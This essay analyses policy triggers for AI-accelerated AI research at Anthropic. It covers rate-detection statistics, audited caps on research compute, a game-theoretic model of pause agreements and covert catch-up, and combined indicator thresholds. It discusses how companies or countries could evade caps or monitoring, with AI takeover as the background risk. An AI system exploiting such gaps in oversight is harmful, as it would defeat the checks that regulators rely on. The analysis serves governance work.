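A rate trigger reacts late because estimating a rate requires several models released over time. Suppose a company normally gains 10 index points a year, finishes a model every two months and can measure each one to within about 2 points (one standard error). Its progress then doubles to 20 points a year. Six months later it has four models, and the 95% interval for its new rate runs from about 9 to 31 points a year, which still includes the old rate. After a year it has seven models and an interval of about 16 to 24, which excludes the old rate, but by then it has made what used to be two years' worth of progress.

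After a year of faster progress at Anthropic, METR's real interval was no narrower. It ran from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, even with data on unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's published estimates had also risen, from at least 1.5 in one model's documentation to about 1.7 in another's. Outsiders with only public models would have detected the change even later.

The policy partly solves this problem by letting Anthropic act on progress it "expects" as well as progress it has observed. Anthropic's November determination relied on this wording. The trigger can therefore work before the data are conclusive, but only if the company is willing to act on its own forecast.

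The choice of baseline can matter as much as the data. On the ECI, a threshold of twice the rate before April 2024 would be 16 points per year, which the field had almost reached before AI did much of the research. Twice the rate since then would be 30. Anthropic's newer wording avoids the slower baseline by using the fastest earlier rate, but Anthropic does not say whether that is the fastest rate at Anthropic or across the field. The difference could matter, because METR's estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

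The choice of scale could also decide whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of 2, since METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions about task difficulty. Anthropic could reduce this problem by publishing its index, baseline dates and statistical method before it knows the result.

### Does it matter why progress doubled?

The attribution clause is met if AI, as opposed to extra staff or compute, is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. "Plausible" is a low standard of proof, and METR's estimate of 80% for AI and Tadepalli's of 44% for AI labor probably both meet it. But a company that wanted to avoid the trigger could emphasize the research compute it had added.

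Whether the clause makes sense depends on the rule's purpose. A doubling that comes from a one-time purchase of chips is less likely to continue than one that comes from AI improving AI, so the cause matters for predicting further acceleration. It matters much less to a legislature that needs two years to pass a law, or to testers who get half as much time per model. For them, a rule without the clause would work better and would avoid disputes about causes.

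### The company that measures itself

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each risk report. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The July revision added a second comparison, which made the threshold harder to meet. It took effect one week before the date the August report covered.

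In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz criticizes companies for changing thresholds once they have technically crossed them. The timing of Anthropic's revision partly supports this criticism, but four months later the company announced that it had met the stricter threshold. It would be unlikely to do that if it had made the revision only to avoid the trigger.

The company also has mixed incentives, since fast progress may bring unwelcome duties but appeals to investors. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. On that reading, the company is trying to bring about what its threshold is meant to warn of. Outside measurement would help with both overestimates and underestimates of progress. METR's assessment shows that such measurement is possible, but also how much it depends on the company's cooperation, since Anthropic could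 refuse individual requests and redact what METR published.

### Limiting research compute instead

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the AI industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Anthropic has not slowed down on its own. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was holding back one powerful model but not slowing development broadly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus commits it to hosting outside evaluators but makes the rest of its plan for "pacing the frontier" conditional on other companies joining.

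Companies will join only if they can check that their competitors are slowing down too. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has proposed a way to do this. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to disclose regularly how they use their compute and to let an independent auditor verify the figures. The process would have three steps:

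1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, including who ran it, on which type of chip and for how long.
2. It converts the hours to a common unit, such as the output of an Nvidia H100, and uses AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else.
3. It publishes the share that goes to each purpose.

Capabilities research includes any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It covers experiments, data generation, training and the AI agents that help with any of these. Larsen and Dean admit that it is hard to say what counts. In their example, a hypothetical company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for customers and 4% for other research, including safety.

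The second part of the proposal caps the share used for capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

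Limiting development to a fixed percentage of a company's compute would delay progress once but would not keep slowing it down. Epoch AI estimated that about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to development. If that share fell to 15%, development would get a quarter as much compute. A company whose compute doubles every six months would make up the loss in a year. After that, its development compute would grow as fast as before but stay a year behind where it would have been.

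Anthropic has published a snapshot of compute allocation, but Larsen and Dean want regular, audited figures. Such figures would be useful even without a cap, because they could settle much of the disagreement between METR and Tadepalli.

### If AI labor can replace experiments

The proposed cap covers AI researchers, because they run on the company's own chips, but it limits only the number of chips they use, not how much work they do. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls roughly 5- to 10-fold per year on two of the benchmarks discussed earlier, so the same chips could soon run many more AI researchers, or better ones.

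Suppose a cap cuts compute for experiments to a quarter, while more efficient models quadruple research labor. The formula from the section on research hours, with equal weights on labor and compute, gives the following results.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort compared with before |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (labor and compute are complements) | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 (labor and compute are substitutes) | 1.56 |

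The same cap could halve research effort, leave it unchanged or let it rise by more than half. Whitfill and Wu's data were compatible with elasticities from about zero to above 2, so the effect of a cap is very uncertain. Even in the last row, the cap lowers effort, which would have reached 2.25 without it.

Companies could also move research outside the cap by renting AI labor from a competitor or learning from work that customers do with their models. Larsen and Dean guard against the second by counting customer data separately if the company trains on it. To detect the first, an auditor would also need to see the company's payments to other AI providers. The capability rate is a useful check. If progress hardly slows after a cap takes effect, either the company is avoiding the cap or AI labor is making up for the missing compute.

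### How long could an agreement last?

Countries face the same problem as companies, because one that slows down may fall behind a rival. The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a leading country and a follower six months behind it that agree to pause AI development. In his model, capability grows according to:

dF/dt = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

F is capability, K is total compute, x is the share of compute used for capabilities research, and φ(F) is how much better models speed up research. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so four times the research compute only doubles the pace. The follower also learns from the leader, and this learning accounts for 81% of its progress at first. It learns less as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months rather than six to catch up with a leader that had stopped.

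During a pause, the capability gap stays the same but both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. After two years each country has 16 times as much, and its own research could go four times as fast. A follower that secretly broke the agreement would then catch up in 5.7 months. The leader has less time to notice and respond, so inspections have to become more frequent, which makes them more expensive. The agreement stops being worthwhile when this monitoring costs more than a country gains from cooperating. In Gan's example this happens when the catch-up time falls to 6.9 months, almost 19 months into the pause.

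If both sides also carry out verified safety research, the agreement can last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring has a larger effect, extending it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost rules it out from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, longer than any of these periods. At the outset, a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so the agreement would need far more monitoring.

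The exact number of months means little, because Gan took many of his inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenario and assumed others, including how much each country values the outcome. The mechanism is more convincing. An agreement that freezes capability but lets compute grow becomes easier to break, even if everybody complies. In the model, freezing the number of chips would stop the response time from shrinking. A regulator who tracked only the rate of capability growth would measure no progress throughout the pause and miss the growing danger.

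### One trigger or several?

Since every measure misses something, a rule could combine several. The following four quarterly readings are from an invented laboratory, and those that have crossed their thresholds are in bold.

| Reading | Threshold | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain compared with the baseline rate | 2 times | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | **2.1** |
| Share of research compute that runs AI researchers | 25% | 8% | 18% | **30%** | **45%** |
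| Labor uplift | 3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | **3.2** | **4.5** |
| AI-written code per hour of human review, compared with a year earlier | 4 times | 2 | **5** | **8** | **12** |

A rule based on the capability rate alone would not take effect until the fourth quarter. A rule that any one of the four readings can trigger would take effect in the second, but would also cause more false alarms. To compare the rules, suppose each reading has a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 70% chance of detecting a real acceleration, and that the errors are independent.

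| The rule applies if | First applies | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of detecting a real acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability rate crosses | Q4 | 10% | 70% |
| Any one reading crosses | Q2 | 34% | 99% |
| Any two cross | Q3 | 5% | 92% |
| All four cross | Q4 | 0.01% | 24% |
| The capability rate or any two of the others cross | Q3 | 13% | 94% |

A rule that requires any two readings does better on all three counts than one that uses the capability rate alone. But errors in the readings are unlikely to be independent. If staff start building tools just because it has become easy, reported uplift and the amount of code could both rise without much benefit to research. If those two readings were always wrong together, the two-reading rule's chance of a false alarm would be 11% instead of 5%. A good combination therefore uses readings from different sources, such as chip logs,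 benchmark scores and review records.

The two-reading rule would also miss a doubling caused entirely by new chips, since only the capability rate would cross its threshold. The last rule in the table would catch it but would also produce more false alarms, which is acceptable if the first response is undemanding. Anthropic's policy already suggests that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds could trigger less demanding measures. At the invented laboratory, the second-quarter jump in unreviewed code could bring in outside evaluators to check the figures, and the third-quarter readings could require a full external review. The most expensive security measures and any delay in development would wait until the capability rate itself had doubled.
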